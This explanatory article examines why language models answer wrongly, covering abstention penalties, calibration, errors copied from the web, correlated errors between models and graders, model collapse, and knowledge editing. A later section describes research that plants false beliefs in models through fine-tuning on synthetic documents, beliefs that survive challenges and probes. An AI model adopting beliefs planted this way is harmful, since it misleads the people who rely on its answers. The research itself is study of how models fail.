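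Kalai and colleagues usually express the rule as a reward for abstaining. A penalty of 3 is equivalent to giving 75% credit for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses another version, in which, at a threshold of 85%, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. For a given threshold, all these versions favour answering in the same cases, and all require the model to estimate p.

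### Four leading models and a stated penalty

For their *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in February 2026. Newer models have since replaced all four. The researchers asked the questions first with no scoring rule, then with a line stating the threshold and the credit for abstaining. With one exception, the models abstained more each time the threshold rose.

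The next table shows results for a penalty of 1. The share of wrong answers is the share of right answers minus the score without the rule.

| Model | Right, no rule | Wrong, no rule | Score, no rule | Score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

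Stating the rule helped every model. The models could also guess more when told to. With no rule, Opus 4.5 left about 33% of the questions unanswered. When the prompt told it always to make its best guess, its share of right answers rose from 37% to 46%. Assuming it then answered nearly everything, about 27% of the extra guesses were right, so it had been sensible to leave those questions unanswered.

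GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, changed even more. It declined 63.2% of the questions when given no rule but only 1.5% when told to guess. About 9% of the extra guesses were right.

At the higher penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that a model gave fewer than three right answers for every wrong one, so it was right on fewer than 75% of the questions it chose to answer. At a penalty of 9, each model was right on fewer than 90%.

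A model can follow the rule and still get a negative score if it is overconfident. A model that believes it has an 80% chance of being right should answer at a penalty of 3, but if its real chance is 60%, it loses 0.6 points on average. Stating the penalty more clearly wouldn't fix this overconfidence.

When the models answered only once, they evidently didn't make full use of the information they had about whether they were guessing. In a second version of the test, each model answered twice, compared its two answers and abstained if they disagreed, which is a crude sign of guessing. At a penalty of 1, this raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.46 to 0.55 and GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30, and it helped at the higher penalties too.

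### Models that ignore the penalty

Other researchers found that models responded much less to a stated penalty. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested models including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 on school mathematics, graduate-level science and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The models still answered almost every question when the researchers raised the penalty for a wrong answer to 100, a level at which a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure.

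The models' accuracy and stated confidence didn't change much either. So a large penalty didn't make the models try harder, or at least not in a way that produced more right answers. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

When wrong answers on Humanity's Last Exam carried a penalty of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's decisions about whether to answer agreed with its stated confidence only 26% of the time. Wang and colleagues then had a program make these decisions by applying the threshold rule to the confidence each model stated. This raised GPT-5-mini's score from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. They conclude that models' stated confidence often reflects their uncertainty, but that their decisions don't follow it.

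The second half of that conclusion is better supported than the first. Even with the program making the decisions, all ten models in the main comparison scored below zero on Humanity's Last Exam. Gemini 3 Flash stated an average confidence of 89% there, with a calibration error of 0.50. So the models didn't apply the rule, and on very hard questions their confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right.

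The models Kalai and colleagues tested may have reacted when these didn't because they were mostly larger, or because SimpleQA asks for short facts while the other tests mostly require reasoning. The form of the rule probably doesn't explain the difference, since Kalai and colleagues got similar results in a small trial that used penalties instead of abstention credit. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) also found that frontier models barely responded to penalties in the prompt, so the SimpleQA results are among the more favourable.

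### Wording can matter more than the threshold

A rise in abstention is not necessarily a response to stakes. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the two using 12 versions of four small open models, each saved after a different stage of post-training. The questions came from TriviaQA and PopQA, and the prompts stated the threshold in Kalai and colleagues' wording.

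At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of the questions on average. Adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by just 0.8 percentage points.

The models were already abstaining on 93% of questions at the 50% threshold, which left little room for a further increase. This doesn't explain the whole result, because abstention was far lower without the extra line, and the higher threshold reduced it by another 5.5 points. Other wording changes also had large effects. Two paraphrases of the same rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%, and a line that permitted abstention without giving a threshold produced 55%.

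The models also made decisions that no consistent use of the rule could explain, such as declining a question at a low threshold and answering it at a higher one. This happened on an average of 13.5% of questions, and on 40% for one version. A stated threshold might conceivably change what a model believes about its own answer, but random inconsistency seems at least as likely an explanation.

Moon also ran a test in which models didn't have to estimate their own accuracy. The prompt showed a model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and then gave the rule. At a stated probability of 80%, for example, the model should give the answer if the threshold is 50% and withhold it if the threshold is 90%. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the average was 0.037. The scale gives low scores to models that respond gradually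 to the threshold, but one gradual response with its thresholds in the right places would still score 0.22.

Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 on this test. But with the "I abstain" line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention on ordinary questions by only about three points. They could apply a threshold to a number given in the prompt, but they hardly did so when they had to judge an answer themselves.

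Moon's models have between 3 and 32 billion weights, so these results don't carry over directly to frontier systems. In three model families, the larger model responded more to the threshold when the prompt supplied the probability. This finding and the SimpleQA results of Kalai and colleagues make it plausible that the response to stated stakes improves with capability.

### Letting a program decide

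If models apply the rule badly, a developer can have a program decide which answers to give. In one of Moon's experiments, each model answered every question and then estimated how likely its answer was to be correct. A program adjusted these estimates to match the model's actual accuracy and withheld any answer whose adjusted estimate fell below the threshold.

| Threshold | Answered by the model's own decision, with the "I abstain" line | Answered with the program | Accuracy of the program's answers |
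|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 9% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 8% | 4% | 89% |

The program necessarily responded to the threshold. At the 50% threshold, it gained far more than the models' own decisions did, but its advantage at the two higher thresholds was small or uncertain.

The adjustment needs questions with known answers, which is a problem for obscure facts. When Moon calibrated the program on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA's more obscure questions, it answered 29% of them at the 75% threshold and scored worse than if it had never answered. A developer could make the same mistake by calibrating a medical chatbot on common drugs and then using it for questions about rare ones.

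### Confidence matters, but the bar hardly moves

A model's confidence can influence whether it answers. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, turned SimpleQA into a multiple-choice test and recorded the probability that GPT-4o, now an old model, gave its chosen option. They then asked the same questions with an option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained more often when its earlier confidence was low, and was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. Confidence predicted abstention roughly ten times as strongly as question difficulty did.

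To test whether confidence affects abstention, the researchers altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B along a direction associated with high or low confidence. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when they pushed confidence down hardest and 7.0% of the time when they pushed it up hardest. This is good evidence that something like confidence drives the decision to abstain.

Kumaran and colleagues also found that models abstained more when the prompt stated a higher threshold. But Moon points out that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. With four options, even a blind guess has a 25% chance of being right, so GPT-4o should never have abstained under the rule. The prompt designed for GPT-4o hardly worked on Gemma, so the team tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. This shows that Gemma can respond to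 a threshold, but not that it would do so with whatever wording a user chose.

The clinical study by Yamin and colleagues, which compared models' stated probabilities with their decisions, supports the same conclusion. They tested GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and a Llama 4 model on heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. For each patient, a model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

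The models' decisions contained some information that their stated probabilities left out. On average, using the decisions as well as the probabilities reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama. As the stated probability rose, decisions clearly moved towards a positive diagnosis in nine of the 16 combinations of model and problem, and clearly moved the opposite way in only one.

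This result is compatible with GPT-5-mini contradicting its own stated confidence most of the time, because Yamin and colleagues deliberately assumed nothing about how bad each kind of error is. A model that always diagnoses heart disease above a probability of 60% would pass their test, whether a missed case means mild chest pain or death. It would fail a test that changes the penalty for errors and checks whether the 60% threshold changes too. Confidence seems to affect what models do, but the level of confidence they require depends much more on training and wording than on the stakes.

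### Can training teach a model to adjust?

Developers can use the scoring rule as a reward. *Honesty over Accuracy* gave models 1 point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer. Models trained with different penalties learned different degrees of caution on logic puzzles, mathematics and medical questions. However, separate models, each trained with one penalty, did better than a single model meant to adjust to the penalty in the prompt. This is a difficulty for a general chatbot, because the same people ask it both pub quiz questions and questions about prescriptions.

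Moon tried to teach the rule to OLMo 3, a model with 7 billion weights, using examples at thresholds of 50% and 90%. The trained model answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. When trained on four thresholds instead of two, the model did answer more questions at lower thresholds: 64% at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%, a threshold not used in training.

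Then Moon added a harmless sentence asking for a short reply. At the 75% threshold, the first trained model went from answering 1% of the questions to more than 90%, and the second answered 93%. The caution had depended on prompts that looked like the training prompts. Local pressure predicts this result, but the evidence comes from one light form of fine-tuning on one small model. The same method worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which scored above zero at a threshold it hadn't trained on.

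Users rarely state a penalty. A person asking about a lift's capacity expects the model to work out that an overestimate could kill someone. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that tests without a stated rule could measure whether a model can judge how serious an error would be. Such tests are hard to build because someone has to put a number on each harm.

### Do important questions get more thought?

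A careful person takes longer to answer when a mistake would matter. Reasoning models could do the same, and it should help, since thinking lets leading models recall many facts they have encoded but can't produce directly. No study seems to have directly tested whether models think longer when a question is important.

Difficulty affects how long models think. *GIM* (2026), a test that combines several kinds of reasoning, found that essentially every model wrote longer reasoning for harder problems, with length growing roughly exponentially with difficulty. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) examined the setting that lets a user request more or less reasoning, and found that it had only a modest effect on length and almost none in arithmetic. The researchers interpret the setting as an upper limit, and think training largely determines how much reasoning each problem gets. If they are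 right, a model will think longer about a question where a mistake would be dangerous only if training taught it to, or if the question is also hard.

Researchers could test this directly and fairly easily. They could ask a model for the boiling point of an obscure solvent, once for a crossword and once for a laboratory procedure where a mistake could start a fire, then compare the length of the reasoning and the accuracy of the answers. The two versions would need to be equally long and have the same right answer. Many medical questions don't meet the second condition. For example, the low-stakes version might be a quiz question about the safe dose for adults, and the high-stakes version might come from a parent asking about a child, for whom the safe dose is different.

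### Are medical answers better than trivia answers?

Developers have obvious reasons to put more effort into questions about medicine than into questions about village churches. Testing whether that effort worked would require error rates for both kinds of question, measured the same way across several generations of models. No clean comparison of this kind appears to exist.

Comparing scores on existing tests doesn't show whether models are more careful when a mistake would matter. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, grades whole replies against criteria written by doctors, while SimpleQA grades one short answer as right, wrong or not attempted. A difference between the two scores could come entirely from the format.

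AA-Omniscience uses the same format for health and many other subjects, but its designers choose difficult questions. If models improved mainly in medicine, the designers would remove more medical questions as too easy, and those left could look as hard as questions in other subjects.

Auditors writing in the medical journal *BMJ Open* judged 49.6% of 250 chatbot answers to health questions problematic. This is a reason to doubt that developers had solved the problem in medicine, but it is little evidence of current error rates, because the chatbots ran on models from early 2025 and the auditors wrote their prompts to mislead. "Problematic" is also a different measure from "wrong", and without equally misleading questions about trivia, we can't tell whether the chatbots were more careful about health.

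### A study that would settle it

Researchers could write four sets of short questions that differ in what is at stake and in how likely developers are to have measured the answers.

| | Developers probably measure it | Developers probably don't |
|---|---|---|
| An error could do serious harm | Maximum dose of a common painkiller | Interaction between two seldom-used drugs |
| An error does little harm | Well-known benchmark trivia | Founding year of a village church |

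Within each column, the researchers would match questions by the number of documents that contain the fact, estimated from an open collection of training text, and by the number of plausible answers. They shouldn't match on whether an old model got the question wrong, because newer models would then appear to improve partly by chance. They would turn search off. They would also count abstentions separately from wrong answers, since a model can reduce its medical errors by refusing more medical questions.

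They would then test an old and a new model from the same developer and compare the improvements:

extra improvement = (old error − new error on high-stakes questions) − (old error − new error on low-stakes questions)

Suppose the error rate fell from 40% to 25% on rare drug interactions and from 40% to 33% on equally rare facts about churches. The improvement on drug interactions would be 15 − 7 = 8 percentage points larger. With 1,000 questions in each set, the margin of error on that difference would be about 6 points, or usually less if both models answer the same questions, so an 8-point difference would barely be large enough to detect.

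The right-hand column matters most for ungraded answers. If medical answers improved more only where developers measure them, the developers' work helped only with those questions. If answers about rare drug interactions also improved more than answers about church facts, work on some medical questions probably helped with ungraded ones too. If both improved equally, that would suggest that whatever made the new model better had little to do with the stakes.

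## Why do small errors persist?

Small errors can last for years because the usual remedies work poorly on them. Models copy errors from the web, and a second model used to check the first often makes the same mistake. Correcting one statement can leave the model's answers to related questions unchanged, and hardly anyone reports a wrong answer about something trivial. It is less clear how many small errors carry over from one version of a model to the next.

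### How a meaningless phrase got into models

A scanning electron microscope produces an image by moving a beam of electrons across a sample. There is no such thing as a vegetative electron microscope, but by April 2025 Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy".

A Russian chemist noticed the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in a paper on wastewater and posted a comment about it in November 2022. The fraud investigator Alexander Magazinov then suggested a source, according to Retraction Watch (2025), a site that reports on problems in scientific publishing. A 1959 article printed in two columns has "vegetative" in the left column, directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. Software that read straight across the page would have joined them.

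*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) describes a second accident. In Farsi, the words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and two Iranian papers used the English phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in 2017 and 2019. The publisher MDPI later corrected the phrase in another paper to "scanning electron microscopy", which supports mistranslation as the explanation.

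Snoswell and colleagues tested which models had learned the phrase by having them continue snippets of the original papers. GPT-3, from 2020, consistently wrote "vegetative electron microscopy". The older GPT-2 and BERT did not, while the later GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still made the error. The researchers then compared what was public about each model's training data and concluded that the phrase most likely came from Common Crawl, a free collection of billions of web pages. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* explains that they could infer this only because OpenAI had named Common Crawl in its paper on GPT-3.

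The evidence for Common Crawl is circumstantial. GPT-3 was much larger than GPT-2 and BERT, so the older models may have been trained on the phrase without storing it. The test also doesn't establish that a model believes the technique exists. A model that continues a passage from a source has encoded the phrase, but it might still answer, if asked directly, that there is no such technique.

Magazinov suspected that the later papers got the phrase from a language model. The tests show only that models could have written it, although Freethink writes that they seemingly proved him right. Most of the papers had authors from Iran, so the Farsi error could explain many of them without AI, and the papers from 2017 and 2019 came out before GPT-3.

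### Why the phrase stayed

Pretraining has no way to reject a phrase like "vegetative electron microscopy", because the loss rewards predicting whatever text comes next, and in some training documents "electron microscopy" follows "vegetative".

Publishers were slow to correct the papers containing the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". Springer Nature retracted one in 2024. Elsevier at first defended another because the journal's editor accepted the phrase as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", but later issued a correction. A correction on a publisher's website doesn't change the copies that Common Crawl has already collected. A developer who trains a new model from scratch on those copies can reintroduce the error, even after removing it from the previous model.

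Snoswell and colleagues point out that filtering the training text for the phrase would work, but would also remove the articles that explain the mistake. They suggest that the phrase may now be a permanent part of AI systems. That seems too pessimistic for this phrase, which has become famous. Recent training text probably contains many statements that it is nonsense, so current models may well recognize the mistake.

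Most small errors never get this attention. "Vegetative electron microscopy" sounds odd even to people outside science, whereas a wrong founding date for a village church looks like any other date. Snoswell and colleagues' method can trace only errors that somebody has already noticed.

### Different models, same mistakes

Asking a second model helps catch errors only if the two models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using the answers that hundreds of models had given to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two had picked the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

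| Set of answers | Models | Questions | Agreement if models picked wrong options at random | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. On Helm, the researchers' statistical model predicts that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would agree on about 74% of their shared errors. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. The researchers found no public statement of a connection between the two.

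These figures probably overstate how many false beliefs the models share, for two reasons. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even two people who had never met would pick the same wrong option more often than chance. The official answers may also contain mistakes. Suppose two models both miss 100 questions, but on 30 of these the official answer is wrong and both models are right. They agree on all 30. If they also agree on 30 of the other 70, their measured agreement is 60%, but their agreement on real errors is only 43%. Mistakes in the official answers make up a larger share of accurate models' apparent errors, which could explain part of these models' higher agreement.

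Models should also agree less on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice ones. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for, each gave a different wrong answer. Models can invent different answers, but those that learned an error from the same web page are likely to repeat it. Checking an answer against a second model is therefore better for detecting invented answers than errors learned from the web.

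### When one model grades another

Developers often use one model to grade another's answers, so shared errors can distort the grades. Suppose the grader compares each answer with its own. The grader gets 80% of the questions right and the other model gets 70%. Both are right on 65% of the questions and both are wrong on 15%.

If the two models give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both miss, the grader accepts wrong answers to 9% of all questions. It also rejects right answers to 5% of all questions, because its own answers there are wrong. The measured accuracy is therefore 65 + 9 = 74%, four points above the true 70%. If the models gave the same wrong answer to only a third of the questions they both miss, the grader's mistakes would cancel out and the measured accuracy would be 70%.

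Kim and colleagues found that graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. The models they tested are now outdated, but the arithmetic applies to any grader without an independent source of answers.

If the grades serve as rewards, training can reinforce an error that the model and the grader share, because the grader gives the false answer full marks. This is a practical version of the problem that Friedl and colleagues analysed. A grader that checks against an official answer or a reliable document avoids this problem, but an obscure fact may have no official answer, and a document may contain the original error.

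### Learning from other models' text

Models increasingly learn from text that other models wrote, either because developers generate it on purpose or because it is already on the web. The AI researcher François Chollet told Freethink that he expects this to spread errors like the microscopy phrase more and more.

Training on model-generated text may cause models to lose rare facts. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before, and found that rare content disappeared first.

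A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a training set contains 10,000 statements, one of which gives a minor composer's birthday. A model that has learned this text perfectly writes 10,000 new statements, each with a one in 10,000 chance of giving the birthday. The chance that none of them does is:

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%

If the next model learns only from the new statements, it can't recover a birthday that they leave out. The chance that the birthday has disappeared after five rounds is about 73%, compared with about 4% for a fact that starts with ten mentions.

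Rare errors can disappear in the same way, so random loss alone doesn't favour falsehood over truth. But post-training can favour common errors, because reward tends to make a model give its most likely answer nearly every time. If that answer names the wrong architect for a church, the right name almost disappears from what the model writes about the church, and so from the next model's training text.

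*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) showed that models avoid collapse if developers add generated text to the original human text instead of replacing that text with it. If only one document gives a composer's birthday, that document then stays in the training set.

But generated pages that contain an error can still outnumber the correct document. If one human-written page names the right architect and nine generated pages name the wrong one, a model that predicts this text well will give the wrong name about 90% of the time. The practical effect depends on how well developers filter the generated text, and they can hardly check its accuracy on facts that nobody has verified.

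### Correcting a fact but not its consequences

Correcting one error can leave related errors in place. If a developer corrects a model's answer about who built a lighthouse, the model should also stop listing the lighthouse among the works of the engineer it wrongly named, and should give the right engineer's nationality when someone asks where the builder came from. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested such edits on models that are now old in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, and found that these related answers often didn't change.

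When training corrects one answer, the effect on another depends on how much the gradients for the two answers overlap. For example, knowing who built a lighthouse is enough to tell whether it belongs on a particular engineer's list of works. But a question about the builder and a question about the list use different words and may depend on different weights, so training on one can leave the model's answer to the other nearly unchanged.

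Slocum and colleagues used 24 falsehoods to compare three ways of changing what a model believes. For each falsehood, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true.

- **Prompting:** another model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each falsehood, and the researchers used the most effective one.
- **Direct editing:** a program called AlphaEdit changed the weights so that a particular subject led to a new answer, such as 450 °F for baking cakes. The researchers split each description into single-sentence edits.
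- **Synthetic documents:** the researchers fine-tuned the model on generated texts that treated the falsehood as true.

| Method | Does the model use the falsehood in related tasks? | Does it keep to the falsehood when challenged? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Usually | Often not |
| Direct editing | Seldom | Seldom |
| Synthetic documents | Usually | Usually, unless the falsehood contradicts basic science or history |

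Direct editing often changed one aspect of the story without producing a coherent belief. Fine-tuning on documents had much wider effects. For example, training on a false law of gravity changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The variety of the documents was a major reason for these wider effects. Some of them may be less impressive than they look, because the documents were based on descriptions that already spelled out some consequences of each falsehood.

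### False beliefs that survive scrutiny

After their main model, Llama 3.3 70B, had learned falsehoods from documents, Slocum and colleagues told it that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. This weakened the planted beliefs only slightly.

They also planted six falsehoods in Qwen3-32B, which can reason before answering, and used four methods to make it think for longer. More thinking had almost no effect. When asked about cakes, the model mentioned that 350 °F was common advice but still settled on 450 °F. If a model adopted a view early in its reasoning, it rarely dropped that view later. The test stopped at 1,200 tokens, beyond which the model only repeated itself. Current models can reason for much longer, so they may do better.

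Looking inside the model doesn't always expose a falsehood either. The researchers planted 20 false and 20 true statements in a small Llama model and trained probes to tell them apart. The probes caught most of the falsehoods but missed all of those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about slightly earlier events. These were the most plausible falsehoods in the test, and mistakes about obscure facts are usually plausible too.

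Correcting a false belief may be easier than planting one, because a true statement fits better with everything else the model has learned. That advantage is probably small for an isolated fact like a church's founding date.

Cost is a bigger obstacle. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 synthetic documents to teach a model each falsehood, and later researchers used 10,000. At the lower number, correcting a million small errors would take ten billion documents. A developer might do this for a dangerous mistake about a drug, but not for every mistake about a village church. Training on many new facts can also damage a model's answers about other facts, as Kaplan and colleagues found.

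*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tested a method that uses fewer documents per fact. Researchers trained a model on a few hundred documents about each of many facts, with the relevant fact stated in the prompt, hoping it would learn to believe whatever the prompt stated. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but the model gave up the belief under repeated challenges more easily than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

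Web search can correct a chatbot's answer in one conversation, but it doesn't change the model's weights. The error is still there the next time the model answers from memory.

### Who would report it?

Developers can correct only the errors they find or hear about. People who ask about obscure facts have trouble spotting errors to report, because most of them don't already know the answer.

Suppose 50 people a year ask a chatbot when a village church was built, and it gives 40% of them a wrong date. If one in 20 of the people given a wrong date notices, and one in 100 of those who notice reports it, the developer can expect one report every 100 years. At the same rates, a question that ten million people ask each year would produce 2,000 reports a year.

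Even a published correction doesn't always fix a chatbot's error. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online, before and after it published articles about them. It recorded 39 major errors in five months. Some errors disappeared after publication, while others remained.

The count of 39 errors doesn't give an error rate. A better answer after publication doesn't show that a model's belief has changed, because chatbots can search and may have found the article.

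The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, wrote 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia for *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). On average, chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the stories. All of them rejected the claim that Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. The summaries that search engines place above their results did worse but still challenged most of the stories.

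The two tests used different claims, so the three-quarters figure isn't a success rate for Full Fact's questions. Both tests also used falsehoods that fact-checkers had investigated. A chatbot that looks up a mistaken claim about a village church will probably find no fact-check, and may find only the page the claim came from.

### Errors that come and go

Some errors are hard to correct because the chatbot doesn't always make them. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* tested chatbots with the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Some answers changed from one day to the next, although many were reliable and none repeated the main falsehoods behind some of the more sensitive political questions.

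TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report, gives an example from the trial. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer is 2025, when the women's team won its latest European title.

A small error can easily persist after a user complains about it. If a chatbot gives the wrong year one time in five, a developer who checks the complaint by asking the question once has an 80% chance of getting the right answer and may conclude that nothing is wrong.

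Other errors in the trial came from outdated information. On 15 September 2026, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Several chatbots said asylum seekers received £8.86 a week, but the rate had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. An old figure has often had years to spread across the web, so a model may learn it from many more documents than the new one. Checking the training text when it was written wouldn't prevent such errors, because the text was correct then.

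A chatbot can also produce a new error from correct information. When asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026, Gemini took the total up to and including 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals to get 12,210. The subtraction is right, but the result includes arrivals on 1 August. Correcting stored facts would not prevent this kind of mistake.

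### From one version to the next

Full Fact's trial measured consistency from day to day, not whether errors survive when a developer releases a new model. The microscopy phrase survived several releases, from GPT-3 in 2020 to GPT-4o in 2024, but it is a single example, and researchers chose it because it was already notorious.

Average scores can't explain why small errors persist, because they don't show which errors persisted. GPT-6 Astra gave fewer than half as many wrong answers as GPT-5 on Artificial Analysis's test of specialist facts. The totals would be the same whether all of Astra's errors were left over from GPT-5 or all of them were on questions that GPT-5 didn't get wrong.

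To measure persistence, researchers would have to put the same obscure questions to successive versions, with search turned off, and keep every answer. They would ask each question several times and select those to which the old version repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. Then they would calculate:

persistence = questions on which the new version gives the same wrong answer ÷ questions selected

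Suppose researchers select 200 questions that the old version of a model got wrong. The new version gets 100 right, repeats the old error on 70 and gives a different wrong answer to 30, so 35% of the errors persist. The 30 new wrong answers are probably guesses, since the model replaced one falsehood with another. The 70 repeated errors more likely come from the training text or from something the developer carried over between versions.

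Testing a model from another company could help distinguish between those two explanations. If it gave the same wrong answer to 60 of the 70 questions, the errors would probably come from web pages that both companies used. If it repeated only five of the errors, the cause would more likely be the first developer's own data or training.
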